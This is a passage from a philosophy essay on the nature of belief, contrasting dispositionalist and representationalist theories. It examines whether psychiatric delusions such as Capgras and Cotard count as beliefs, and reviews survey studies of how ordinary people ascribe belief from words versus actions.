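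Schwitzgebel could reply that the pattern exists no matter how we work it out. He would still need to explain why each belief goes with the dispositions it does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make the same complaint. Schwitzgebel's arguments against representationalism do not answer it, because problems with a rival theory do not explain where the patterns come from.

### Which beliefs are stored

Schwitzgebel's "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!" attacks what he calls industrial-strength representationalism, a view in the spirit of Jerry Fodor and Mandelbaum. An excerpt, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), lists four claims he thinks the view's defenders are committed to. The table applies them to his example of Cynthia, who believes there is beer in her fridge.

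| Claim | What it means for Cynthia |
|---|---|
| Presence | Her mind contains a representation with the content "there is beer in the fridge" |
| Discreteness | The representation is either there or not, apart from brief or rare exceptions |
| Kinematics | When she goes to get a beer, this representation and a desire cause her to go because of their contents |
| Specificity | She acts on particular stored representations, and not on others with similar contents |

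Cynthia also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles in the fridge, fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on. She can't have stored infinitely many representations. Representationalists usually reply that she stores a few *core* beliefs and that the rest are *tacit*, meaning she can quickly derive them from those.

Schwitzgebel thinks this gives up most of Presence. If Cynthia's beliefs about the beer can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possibilities for each, there are 10⁹ closely related beliefs. Even if she stored only 1 per cent of them, she would have ten million representations about the beer in one fridge. Almost all her beliefs must therefore be tacit, and people would only rarely store a representation of exactly what they believe.

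If everything a person can quickly derive counted as a belief, she would have too many beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so anyone who knows the rule can quickly see that 112 is not divisible by 3. But before they did the sum, most people were only disposed to believe this and didn't yet believe it.

Contradictory beliefs make the problem worse, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If Juliet has stored both the belief that the races are equally intelligent and the belief that they are not, she might tacitly believe that the moon is made of cheese. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could avoid this result by saying that she never combines beliefs from separate fragments. But they would then have to say which of her stored beliefs she can combine before we could tell what she tacitly believes.

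They do suggest a way to find out what people store. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but not the belief that there are fewer than 127, should take longer to agree with the second. They admit that response times alone can't settle the matter, because remembering an old password may take longer than working out for the first time that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that we could separate the time people take to retrieve a belief from the time they take to understand the question. The distinction between stored and unstored beliefs may be real even if it is hard to test, but representationalists have not yet shown how to draw it.

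Moore and Botterill's account of how people store beliefs may help. They argue that people use many formats, including images, smells and maps. A mental map of the kitchen could show where the beer is in relation to everything else without a separate sentence for each fact. Schwitzgebel replies that a map may contain a triangle, whose angles must add up to 180 degrees, but a person who knows no geometry doesn't believe this just because she has the map.

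Even if Cynthia had a map, she would use only part of it when she got up for a beer, and it is hard to say which part. Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification. She may have gone because she thought there was beer in the fridge, or because she thought there was Lucky Lager in the door. He thinks there need not be an exact answer, just as no single sentence gives the precise cause of the First World War.

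### How beliefs change gradually

Suppose Juliet spends ten years working with talented black colleagues, and her bias slowly fades. She stops being surprised by clever remarks, then the grades she gives become fairer, and eventually she judges applicants fairly too. If she once had a stored representation that black people are less intelligent, when did she lose it? Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists have trouble modelling such changes, and he calls this the Problem of Indiscrete Belief.

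They have a partial answer, because access to a representation can come in degrees even if storage doesn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that representations can differ in how many mental systems can use them, how easily they are retrieved and how much they affect behaviour. Juliet's representation could gradually lose its influence while remaining stored. Moore and Botterill add that there may be no definite answer to what she really believes, even if there is a fact about which representations she has.

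Schwitzgebel wrote in 2010 that the all-or-nothing picture comes from metaphors, such as putting sentences in a "belief box", and is not essential to representationalism. His later criticism applies only to those who accept Discreteness. They can explain why Juliet's behaviour changes gradually, but they must still suppose that the representation disappears at some point. If it had already stopped affecting her, its disappearance might affect only how easily she would relapse. A dispositionalist could describe that tendency without deciding whether she had stored anything.

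### An unproven design for the mind

Schwitzgebel suspects that talk of storing and retrieving contents such as "there's beer in the fridge" oversimplifies a far more complicated process. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he argues that representationalists can either say that people store a representation whenever they have the right pattern of dispositions, which makes them dispositionalists using misleading language, or make specific claims about how the mind is built and risk being wrong.

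Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept the risk, and the experiments give them some support. People who sort cards or draw unconscious inferences seem to use representations with parts and structure. The experiments do not show that each of Juliet's beliefs corresponds to one of these representations. But Schwitzgebel describes his own view of the mind's design as a guess or a bet, so he has not shown that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are wrong.

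He also conceded, in reply to a reader, that if Mandelbaum's account of the mind turned out to be perfectly correct, there would be stronger scientific reasons, though perhaps not decisive ones, to use "belief" for stored representations. He can describe how Juliet argues and how she grades, but he doesn't explain why she does both. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would explain it by her separate stores of belief, but they haven't yet shown which beliefs each store contains.

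## Delusions and the attempt to count them as beliefs

Juliet's conflict is ordinary, and she may understand it well. Some psychiatric patients are much harder to make sense of. People with the Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. A man with this delusion may insist that the woman he lives with is an impostor, then happily eat the food she gives him. People with the Cotard delusion are convinced that they are dead, or that their internal organs are gone.

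Both delusions may begin with an odd experience. Tumulty (2011) explains in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* that some researchers think a Capgras patient recognises his wife's face but doesn't feel the usual warmth towards her, and concludes that she must be someone else. Unusual experiences of one's own body may play a similar part in the Cotard delusion.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary. Philosophers call the view that delusions are beliefs "doxasticism". Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014), in *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*, give several reasons to accept it. Patients assert their delusions sincerely, and if a doctor asks whether they believe them, they usually say yes. Psychiatrists who know these patients well also think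 they believe them. It would also be hard to say what was wrong with the patients if they believed nothing strange. For example, one woman denied that her left hand belonged to her. A healthy person could imagine the same thing, so her illness seems to lie in believing it.

### What patients fail to infer, do and feel

Many philosophers reject doxasticism because of an argument that Miyazono and Bortolotti set out in order to criticise it:

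1. Many delusions don't play the causal role of beliefs. For example, they don't respond to evidence, fit with the patient's other beliefs, guide action or produce the right feelings.
2. A mental state is a belief only if it plays that role.
3. Therefore many delusions are not beliefs.

The evidence for the first premise is that delusions often show circumscription, meaning a professed belief fails to affect a person's inferences, actions or feelings. LU, a young woman with the Cotard delusion, said she was dead, although she recognised that dead people can't move or talk. Another patient said her husband had died, but also that he was being treated in her own hospital, and the contradiction didn't seem to trouble her.

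Patients' actions can also be at odds with their delusions. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed in the 1910s that patients who claimed to be dogs rarely barked, and that those who claimed to be emperors or popes mostly did humdrum work. Capgras patients often don't look for the person they say has been replaced or report the disappearance to the police. Their feelings can be unexpected too. Tumulty cites two studies in which 30 per cent of Capgras patients had friendly feelings towards the supposed impostor. One man said he was grateful to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute.

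Some critics go further and deny that delusions have any content that a person could believe. The psychiatrist Germán Berrios calls them "empty speech-acts that disguise themselves as beliefs". He might say that a patient who announces her own death cannot explain what she means, but some patients can. In his 2015 paper, Porcher quotes the writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who woke her husband before sunrise, crying with joy, to tell him that they and their dog were all dead. She had concluded that she was in an afterlife that gave her a second chance to be compassionate. She stopped getting irritated by computer problems and was sweet to telemarketers. Her delusion affected what she inferred, did and felt, so it was much less circumscribed than LU's.

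### How many patients act on their delusions

Other patients have acted on their delusions in ways that seriously harmed or endangered them. Miyazono and Bortolotti describe a man who believed he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it, and ended up in hospital with gunshot wounds. Another man believed there was a lizard inside his body and tried to remove it with a knife. Some people with the Cotard delusion lie still and refuse to eat or wash.

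Such cases show that some delusions guide action, but not how many do. Porcher's later chapter, *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, cites two studies that seem to help answer that. Simon Wessely and colleagues (1993) found that 77 per cent of patients had acted on their delusions in the month before they went into hospital. Hans Förstl and colleagues (1991) reviewed 260 cases of delusional misidentification, which includes the Capgras delusion, and found physical violence in 18 per cent.

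Neither figure measures quite what we need to know. Wessely's team asked people who knew the patients whether the patients had "definitely or probably" acted on any of their delusions, and for 77 per cent of patients the answer was yes. As Tumulty points out, the figure fell to about half when the researchers asked only about each patient's main delusion. Of the 79 patients they asked directly, 40 per cent said they had not acted on their main delusion in the past month. The patients' reports often didn't match those of the people who knew them. A relative might have missed some of what a patient did, or blamed the delusion for something the patient did for another reason.

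Förstl's figure is for violence, which is a poor measure of whether patients act on their delusions. Eighteen per cent of 260 is about 47 cases, but the review doesn't report whether these patients were violent because of what they thought about the supposed impostor. A man might hit his wife in an unrelated quarrel. A patient who was never violent may still have acted on his delusion by searching for his real wife or locking his bedroom door.

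How often patients act on a delusion also depends on whether it suggests a course of action. In a 2007 study by Daniel Freeman and colleagues, 96 of 100 patients with delusions of persecution said they had done at least one thing in the previous month to protect themselves, such as avoiding a place they thought was dangerous. It is much less clear what a man should do if he thinks, as one patient did, that there is a nuclear power station inside his body.

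Even a patient who acts on his delusion may not be convinced of it. Alec Buchanan and colleagues (1993) compared 23 patients who sometimes acted on their delusions with 56 who did not. An interviewer pointed out to each patient something that seemed to contradict the delusion. The table gives the responses that Tumulty reports.

| Response to the contradiction | Patients who sometimes acted (23) | Patients who did not act (56) |
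|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 9 | 45 |
| Changed how convinced they were | 12 | 8 |
| Explained it in a way that fitted the delusion | 1 | 0 |

Tumulty thinks that someone who believed the delusion would have tried to explain the contradiction away, and hardly any of the patients did. But people also become less sure of their beliefs when they hear good evidence against them, so the patients whose conviction changed behaved much as believers do. The 54 who ignored the contradiction are better evidence for her view.

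The study found that patients who acted on their delusions were more open to evidence than those who didn't, and tended to be less convinced that the delusions were true. Buchanan and Wessely later suggested that some patients act to find out whether their delusions are true. A man who searches the cellar for his wife may be sure she is there, or may hope to prove himself wrong. Tumulty says that in the second case his search doesn't show a disposition to act as if she were there.

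These studies therefore undermine the claim that delusions never guide action, but they don't show how many patients have the dispositions of a believer. To find out, we would need to know why particular patients act or fail to act.

### Bayne and Pacherie's excuses

The philosophers Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie tried to explain patients' failures to act on their delusions while still counting delusions as beliefs. *In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions* (2005) draws partly on Cherniak's argument that believers need only be minimally rational, and partly on Schwitzgebel's account of belief. As they read Schwitzgebel, someone can depart from the stereotype and still fully believe something if something unusual about their situation excuses or explains the departures. Delusional patients are in very unusual situations, so Bayne and Pacherie hoped to excuse most of their failures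 to act.

Two hypothetical Capgras patients, Martin and Stefan, each say that an impostor has replaced his wife, and neither has gone to the police this week. Martin called the police last month, and his doctor warned him that he might have to go into hospital. He wants to call again but thinks he couldn't look for his wife from a locked ward. He lies awake worrying about her and watches the supposed impostor closely. Stefan isn't afraid of hospital. He chats cheerfully with the supposed impostor over dinner, never asks where his wife might be and sleeps well.

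Martin has the disposition to call the police, but his fear keeps it from showing, as in the cases of excused non-manifestation described earlier. If his doctor promised not to send him to hospital, we would expect him to call them.

Tumulty accepts this kind of excuse, which Bayne and Pacherie give, but she points out that fear of hospital isn't enough by itself. A man who loved his wife and thought kidnappers had taken her would probably risk a few weeks in hospital to save her. Martin's fear excuses him because he also thinks going into hospital would stop him from finding her.

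Martin's excuse might not last for ever. Tumulty imagines a man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago. At first he had to hold back from saying what he believed, but by now he has lost the tendency to say it. If Martin keeps quiet for twenty years, the same may happen to him. We could then explain why he no longer has the disposition to call the police, but we could not excuse him for failing to show it.

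Martin's excuse doesn't apply to Stefan, so Bayne and Pacherie would need a different one. One of several they offer is that a Capgras patient's strange experience keeps confirming his delusion. Every time Stefan looks at his wife, he fails to feel the usual warmth, which gives him fresh evidence that she is someone else. If so, he may be weighing evidence as believers do, although people without his experience can't easily see this.

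Tumulty thinks this could work for the Capgras delusion, because a husband is normally an expert on who his wife is and has some reason to trust himself over his doctor. It would be less convincing for delusions about subjects that many other people know equally well. It also explains only why Stefan *keeps* his delusion. Fresh evidence that his wife was missing should make him more likely to look for her.

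### Whether a lack of motivation is an excuse

Perhaps Stefan believes that his wife is missing but can't summon the motivation to look for her. Many patients with delusions also have schizophrenia, which often weakens motivation. Miyazono and Bortolotti mention depression, blunted emotions and a loss of confidence in one's ability to achieve anything. Patients may also be isolated, with nobody to support what they want to do.

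Tumulty agrees that a lack of motivation might sometimes be an excuse, just as an empty tank can explain why a car with a working engine won't run. But she points to research on schizophrenia suggesting that patients sometimes lack motivation because of how they think. They may have trouble seeing a benefit as important, or keeping it in mind. If Stefan can't hold on to the thought that his wife is missing long enough to conclude that she is in danger, he lacks some of the thoughts and feelings in the stereotype for that belief, as well as the motivation to search. In that case, his lack of motivation would be a sign that he doesn't fully believe she is missing.

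The rest of Stefan's life could help explain why he doesn't search for his wife. If he also leaves his bills unpaid and won't get up for a glass of water when he is thirsty, a general lack of motivation is a plausible reason. But if he spent the morning arguing with his landlord about the heating, we would need to know why he had the energy for that and not for the search. Even the unpaid bills and the untreated thirst wouldn't settle the matter, since the same problem with attention or memory might affect everything he does.

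Stefan's cheerfulness is another difficulty. Bayne and Pacherie say that feelings aren't essential to the stereotype for a belief, rather than trying to excuse his cheerfulness. On their view, patients can believe that an impostor has replaced their wife without feeling anything about it. Tumulty answers that if we leave feelings out, a patient's inferences and actions matter more, and delusional patients often don't fit the stereotype in those ways either. In Porcher's illustration, someone who lacks one of five dispositions has four other ways to match the stereotype, while someone who lacks one of three has only two.

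The effect of leaving out emotional dispositions, as Bayne and Pacherie propose, depends on which dispositions a patient lacks. Suppose a stereotype had five equally important dispositions, one of them emotional, and Stefan had only two, neither of them emotional. Leaving out the emotional one would raise his match from two out of five to two out of four. A patient who had the same two dispositions but was also frantic about his wife would drop from three out of five to two out of four. So the proposal makes it a little easier to count Stefan as a believer, but harder to count patients who are distressed and do nothing. Even for Stefan the change would not be enough, because he still fails to act or to draw the obvious conclusions.

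### Permission to say "believes"

If Stefan has no excuse, Bayne and Pacherie can still appeal to context. On Schwitzgebel's account, we may say that someone believes something despite unexcused departures from the stereotype if those departures don't matter for our purposes. A nurse new to the ward might ask why Stefan won't call his visitor by his wife's name. Her colleague can say that Stefan believes the visitor is an impostor, and the nurse will understand. But if a police officer asks whether Stefan is likely to report a missing person, the same answer would mislead the officer.

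Tumulty argues that this doesn't give Bayne and Pacherie what they wanted, which was to show that delusions *are* beliefs and that philosophers who call them imaginings are wrong. But Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all of Stefan's dispositions, there is no further fact about whether he believes his wife is missing. Saying that he believes it is then a convenient way to refer to those dispositions. If another listener would be less misled by hearing that Stefan imagines it, we could say that instead.

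She points out that people use stereotypes both to describe each other and to criticise those who depart from them, such as someone who praises veganism while eating a pastrami sandwich. If our general practice treated a patient's departures as unimportant, saying that he believed his delusion would be more than convenient. But we can't infer that it does from the fact that people talk about delusional patients as believers. They may have stopped expecting such a patient to be consistent, and so feel free to say that he believes he is dead without expecting him to do anything in particular.

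In 2015, Porcher similarly argued that Schwitzgebel's account justifies Bayne and Pacherie in calling delusions beliefs only on pragmatic grounds, when this won't mislead anyone and there is no better alternative. He thought we have to choose between doxasticism and dispositionalism about delusions. In his view, we can't answer yes or no to the question of whether a Capgras patient believes that a double has replaced his wife, however much we know about the patient, because the ordinary concept of belief is too vague to settle such cases.

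This seems right about Stefan but too strong about Martin. If Martin has the right dispositions and only his fear keeps some of them from showing, on Schwitzgebel's account it is simply true that he believes an impostor has replaced his wife. A dispositionalist can therefore accept that some delusions are beliefs, but she would have to find many more excuses to show that most of them are.

Bayne and Pacherie may not need every delusion to be a belief. In *Delusion and Doxasticism*, Noordhof (2024) cites them as an example of "weak doxasticism", which treats delusions as beliefs but allows that some may be other kinds of state. He argues that the general objections to doxasticism fail, though we may have no grounds for ascribing the belief to some patients. On a view like this, we could say that Martin has the belief and leave Stefan's case open.

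Another way to defend doxasticism is to reject the second premise of the argument against it and say that a belief can fail to do what beliefs normally do. Metapsychology's *Delusions and Beliefs* reviews a book in which Miyazono takes this approach, treating delusions as defective beliefs. A heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart, and Stefan's delusion may similarly be a belief that has gone wrong. This would avoid the need for excuses. But a dispositionalist can't accept it, because she thinks what Stefan believes depends on what he is disposed to do, think and feel, not on what his state is *supposed* to do.

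### Imagining and "bimagining"

Gregory Currie thinks people with delusions are imagining things and mistaking this for belief. On his view, Stefan imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife, and falsely believes that he believes it. This would explain why he says it sincerely but doesn't call the police, since people don't usually report things they have only imagined. The view fits Martin much less well, because he is frightened, has already called the police once and would do so again if he dared. It also doesn't easily explain the man who attacked his second head with an axe.

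Andy Egan suggests that some delusions are states with some features of belief and some of imagination, which he calls "bimagination". On this view, we don't have to classify Stefan's state as simply one or the other. But calling it bimagination doesn't specify which features it has. A patient who searches but feels nothing and a patient who grieves but does nothing might both bimagine that their wives are missing, and we would have to describe their dispositions to tell them apart. Porcher makes a similar complaint in his later chapter, where he says that we gain little or nothing by redescribing delusions in this way.

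### Double bookkeeping

Bleuler was puzzled that his patients seemed to keep one set of accounts for their delusions and another for the world they shared with everyone else, and he called this double-entry bookkeeping. The psychologist Louis Sass revived the idea in the 1990s. Patients check the thoughts in the shared book against evidence and act on them in the usual way, but do neither with the thoughts in the private book. Philip Gerrans gives the example of someone with a violent headache who thinks he has a brain tumour. If the thought were in the shared book, he would soon cross it out after remembering that someone hit him on the head at boxing practice. In the private book, the thought stays because nothing makes him look for a better explanation.

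Porcher (2019), in *Double Bookkeeping and Doxasticism*, considers two arguments that such patients don't believe their delusions. The first is that the patients don't act on their delusions. Porcher finds this inconclusive, because many other patients do act on theirs. In his later chapter he adds that patients who don't act may lack motivation or fear going into hospital.

The second argument is about what it is like to have a delusion. In 1979, Michael Alexander and colleagues published an interview with a man who thought that duplicates had replaced his house and family. When the interviewer asked what he would think if somebody else told him the story, the man said he would find it "extremely hard to believe", and that when he told it himself, he felt as if he were making it up. People don't normally feel this way about things they believe. Porcher thinks this makes the second argument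 more forceful than the first, though still not decisive.

It has the same limitation as the first, because delusions don't feel the same to everyone. Wang called hers a "solid belief", and her husband's suggestion that she was alive meant nothing to her. An argument from experience might even support doxasticism in her case. *A New Defence of Doxasticism about Delusions* (2018), for example, treats belief as a matter of conscious experience, doesn't require believers to reason and behave in certain ways, and concludes that delusions can be beliefs. On such a view, we would have better grounds for saying that Wang believed her delusion than that the man with the duplicate family believed his.

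Two other patients show that experience and action do not always match. Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge who spent thirteen years in asylums, thought that God was turning him into a woman so that he could give birth to a new race. In a legal document, he wrote that his beliefs were an "unshakeable certainty", but denied with the "strongest possible 'no'" that they motivated his actions. He said they were about God and the beyond, and so could never affect what he did in worldly matters.

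Sass quotes a patient who was almost the reverse of Schreber. This patient had strange fears about microwaves and Pepperidge Farm, an American brand of baked foods, and always had some doubt about them, yet had "acted consistently, over long periods of time" as if they were unquestionably true. If we go by conviction, Schreber believed his delusion and the other patient was unsure, but if we go by action, the reverse is true. Saying that both kept two sets of books, or that both were in between believing and not believing, doesn't distinguish them. To do that, we have to say which dispositions each of them had.

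Schreber's denial may not have been entirely accurate. He also described standing in front of a mirror, stripped to the waist and wearing jewellery, and getting the impression that he had a woman's breasts. Someone who wanted to see God's work on his body might do that. But it did not affect his worldly affairs, which was all he had promised the court.

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher thinks that patients like these move between different realities, much as the rest of us do when we become absorbed in a play. This would explain how a man might think that his wife is an impostor while he is in his delusional reality, yet eat the food she gives him when he is back in the everyday one. But to predict what he will do at dinner tomorrow, we would need to know which reality he will be in. Gallagher recognises that his idea needs this kind of evidence, and he suggests studying how often patients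 shift and what the shifts are like. Until someone does so, we can assign each thing a patient does to a reality only after he has done it. Dividing Juliet's mind into fragments has the same problem.

In his later chapter, Porcher says that patients' own accounts lead us to ask what causes their experiences and why they interpret them as they do, rather than whether they believe their delusions. In *Believing in Doxasticism*, a published commentary on Porcher's paper, Rodrigues (2019) tries to settle whether delusions are beliefs by asking about causes. Rodrigues considers two explanations for why patients often describe their delusions in figurative or hesitant language. The delusions may feel dreamlike from the start, or there may be a clash between parts of the patients' thinking that have different standards for what to accept.

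Rodrigues suggests finding out whether patients speak figuratively from the beginning or start to do so as other people challenge their delusions. He also proposes comparing patients with schizophrenia to those with delusional disorder, to see whether therapy that questions their delusions affects their language in the same way. Suppose the man with the duplicate family had at first told his story as plain fact, and had said that it felt made up only after weeks of questions from doctors. We could then take his hesitation as a sign that he had believed the story and was starting to doubt it. If he had said so before anyone argued with him, it would be harder to say that he had ever fully believed it.

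## How ordinary people weigh words against acts

Philosophers who doubt that Capgras patients believe their delusions often suppose that ordinary people would hesitate too. These philosophers think that if a man says his wife is an impostor but goes on living with her, the mismatch should make us reluctant to say he believes it. Tumulty, for example, argues in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* that deluded people won't count as believers if the norms of folk psychology help determine what a belief is. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014) pointed out in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* that nobody had asked ordinary people, so they ran five online studies in the United States.

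### Don and Katherine

In the first study, 121 people read about Don, who recovers well from a brain injury but tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version, Don still eats with Katherine, goes to the movies with her and sleeps in the same bed. In the other, he refuses to do any of this. Some participants said whether Don believes that Katherine is an impostor, and others said whether he thinks so "at least on some level".

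In each of the four groups, between 90 and 100 per cent of people said yes. Don's conduct made no statistically significant difference, but with only about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Rose and colleagues conclude that people see such delusions as "stereotypical beliefs". The answers do not fully support this conclusion, since people can be sure that Don has a belief and still find it a very odd one.

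### Saying it once or every day

The second study compared Don's words with his conduct more directly. In both versions, Don always ate with Katherine, lived with her and slept beside her. In one, he told her only once that she was an impostor, and in the other he told her every day. Each of the 202 participants rated one statement about Don on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

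| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don believes that Katherine is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| Don thinks that Katherine is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Don believes that Katherine is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| Don thinks that Katherine is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

The ratings of 0.19 and −0.35 are too close to zero to count as agreement or disagreement. When Don made a single remark, people went by his conduct and said he believed that Katherine was his wife. When he repeated the remark daily, they said he believed she was an impostor, though he treated her no differently. Rose and colleagues infer that most people take regular assertion as a stronger sign of belief than a long and consistent record of other behaviour.

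Repetition may not fully explain the change. A man who says something so startling once and never mentions it again has probably dropped the idea or didn't mean it. To separate these explanations, Don would have to say it once in the story and then have no chance to repeat it, perhaps because he loses the power of speech.

In a third study, 55 people rated both statements about the Don who speaks every day. Those who rated what he *thinks* agreed on average that he thinks Katherine is an impostor (1.63) and that he thinks she is his wife (0.70). Those who rated what he *believes* agreed on average that he believes she is an impostor (0.96), but their average for the belief that she is his wife (−0.50) did not differ reliably from zero. Rose and colleagues found average agreement with both statements only for the weaker word "thinks", although they say that people ascribe contradictory beliefs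 to Don. The averages also don't show how many individuals agreed with both statements.

### Imagination, spies and mystery novels

The fourth study tested whether people said that Don believes Katherine is an impostor only because they had no better word to choose. It gave 137 people an alternative. Offered a choice between saying that Don "at least on some level thinks" she is an impostor and that he "is just imagining" it, 90 per cent chose "thinks", and 63 per cent chose "believes" when the options were "actually believes" and "just imagines". Participants also said firmly that Don *shouldn't* believe it on his evidence, so they weren't attributing the belief to him because they found it reasonable.

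The 63 per cent is a majority, but more than a third of these people preferred Currie's description of delusions. It is hard to imagine a third of people saying that Mina just imagines that her class starts at 2 pm.

In the fifth study, 120 people read about an office worker, also called Don, who accuses his boss of being a foreign spy. Depending on the version, Don has a delusional disorder or loves mystery novels, and he makes the accusation once or every day. The averages for "Don believes that his boss is a spy" are below, apparently on a scale from 1 to 7.

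| | Says it once | Says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don has a delusional disorder | 3.53 | 5.43 |
| Don loves mystery novels | 3.37 | 4.27 |

Repetition raised the ratings for both men. People took about 11 seconds to answer in either case. Rose and colleagues offer this as evidence that nobody was reluctant to ascribe the delusional belief, since people usually take longer to classify untypical examples. But the story doesn't describe Don doing anything that conflicts with his words, so the answer times don't show whether people would hesitate to ascribe the belief to a man who calls his wife an impostor and then sits down to dinner with her.

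### The same story in 22 countries

In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) presented the story of Don and Katherine to 5,788 people in 26 samples from 22 countries, in 17 languages. The samples included students and non-students, among them Bedouin in Israel and Nasa people in Colombia. In the "Consistent" version, Don refuses to eat, go out or sleep with Katherine. In the "Inconsistent" version, he carries on as before. Participants then chose between "Don believes that Katherine is an imposter" and "Don does not believe that Katherine is an imposter".

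After Rose and colleagues removed 234 people who had misunderstood the story, 91 per cent of those who read the Consistent version said that Don believed it, compared with 80 per cent of those who read the Inconsistent version. With so many participants, the 11-point gap was far too large to be due to chance, though the researchers classify the effect as small.

Conduct made a significant difference in 16 of the 26 samples. The gap was 27 points in Mongolia and 34 in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. Everywhere except Iran and Guangzhou, a clear majority of people who read the Inconsistent version said that Don believed Katherine was an impostor, even though he treated her as his wife. Readers in Iran split about evenly, and the majority in Guangzhou was too small to rule out chance.

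This is strong evidence against the claim that people ascribe a belief only when a person's conduct fits it. It counts less against Schwitzgebel, whom Rose and colleagues list among those who make that claim, because he denies that any single disposition is necessary for belief. They also list Dominic Murphy, but his *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions* (2012) suggests that people may call something a delusion because they take it to be a *belief* they can't explain in the usual ways, which fits Rose and colleagues' results rather well.

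### A fixed order or a heavier weight

Rose and colleagues propose that when someone sincerely asserts something, people take her to believe it, whatever else she does. People consider the rest of her behaviour only if she has said nothing or may not have meant what she said. This ranking of evidence is "lexicographic", like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Rose and colleagues think it may be a universal principle of folk psychology.

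Rose and colleagues' own figures show that not everyone ranks the evidence in this order. If everyone did, the two versions of the story would have produced the same answers. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, the 11-point gap implies that Don's conduct changed the answer of at least about one person in nine, and of about one in three in Guangzhou. The researchers accept that a minority, larger in some places than in others, may not follow this ranking.

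The majority may not follow the rule either. Someone who gives conduct some weight, but speech much more, would also tick "believes" in both versions. She might be almost certain in one and only fairly confident in the other, but a choice between two boxes wouldn't record the difference. The earlier result about the single remark suggests that people do weigh conduct, since they sided with Don's conduct over what he had said.

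Defenders of a fixed order could answer that the rule doesn't apply here because people doubted that the single remark was sincere. But people would then need some way to judge sincerity, and Don's treatment of Katherine is obvious evidence to use. Rose and colleagues reply that we can often tell from the context that someone is sincere, and that philosophers are arguing about people whose sincerity is not in question. They informally asked 25 English speakers about Don, and all of them thought he was probably sincere, but they did not ask the participants.

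### Costly acts and frightened speech

To tell whether people always rank words above acts or just give words more weight, we would need a case in which Don's conduct is stronger evidence. Sharing meals with Katherine is weak evidence that he thinks she is his wife, because he risks so little. Let *p* be the probability he gives to her being an impostor, and suppose that dinner is worth 1 to him if she is his wife and −0.1 if she isn't. He will eat with her as long as 1 − *p* > 0.1*p*, which holds for any *p* below about 0.91, so he could be 90 per cent sure that she is an impostor and still eat with her. Sharing a bed is probably stronger evidence, though a man recovering from a brain injury may have nowhere else to go.

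Suppose that Don signs his savings over to Katherine. He again gains 1 if she is his wife, but he loses 100 if she isn't. He will do this only if 1 − *p* > 100*p*, so *p* must be below 0.01. If people follow a fixed order, they should be just as ready to say that this Don believes she is an impostor. If they weigh the evidence, many should change their minds or start to doubt that he means what he says. Neither set of experiments included an act like this.

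They also did not include anyone who speaks under pressure. The strength of an assertion as evidence of belief depends on how likely the person would be to make it if he didn't believe it. Don gains nothing by calling Katherine an impostor, and it upsets her, so the obvious explanation is that he believes it. Suppose the silent Muscovite of 1937 starts praising Stalin's purges every day. A man who approved of them might do so with probability 0.99, and a frightened man who hated them with probability 0.9. The ratio is only 1.1, so his praise is almost no evidence that he approves, and if he is equally frightened every day, hearing it again adds little.

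The fifth study suggests that people allow for this. They were less inclined to attribute the belief to the man who loves mystery novels, who might be playing a game, than to the man with a delusional disorder, though both said the same thing every day. Rose and colleagues report no direct test of this difference, and the diagnosis alone could have raised the second man's ratings. Still, people don't seem to treat repeated assertion as decisive when they can think of another reason for it. We should expect them to treat Asch's compliers the same way once they know about the group.

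### What the answers show about belief

Participants knew how Don behaved before they chose a word for him. In everyday life, we often hear what someone believes without hearing how they act. Someone told only that Don believes his wife is an impostor might well expect him to have moved out. An experimenter could test this by giving people that one sentence and asking where Don will sleep tonight. If most said "somewhere else", that would show that "believes" leads hearers to expect matching behaviour, even though speakers are willing to use the word when that behaviour is absent.

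This matters for Schwitzgebel's claim that the assumptions behind belief ascription start to break down in such cases. If he meant that people stop ascribing beliefs, the surveys count heavily against him. But he could mean that the ascription no longer supports the usual inferences, which the surveys did not test. He also predicts that people will answer yes when they take a question to be about someone's stated opinion. A story about what Don tells everyone, followed by a question that nobody in the story needs answered, encourages participants to take the question that way. And in the surveys that offered only yes or no, participants could not say that neither answer was quite right.

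Even if we knew exactly how people use "believes", we might not know which states a science of the mind should recognise. *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, a philosophy dissertation, distinguishes the beliefs that people ascribe to each other in ordinary life from the states that some cognitive scientists posit under the same name. Rose and colleagues similarly concede in their 2014 paper that their studies concern the ordinary concept, and say they don't mean to discredit research on the processes behind delusions or proposals to change how we talk. They tend to think that departing from folk psychology counts against a theory, though perhaps not decisively.

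These studies are also something of a problem for Schwitzgebel, because they suggest that people associate belief with sincere, repeated assertion above all. If assertion counts for more than everything Don does at home, then Don matches the dispositional stereotype fairly well, and it is harder to say that he is in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel could reply that readers fill in what the story leaves out, such as what Don feels when he is alone and whether he misses his real wife. Readers who are told that he repeats his claim every day may assume that he also thinks it in private.

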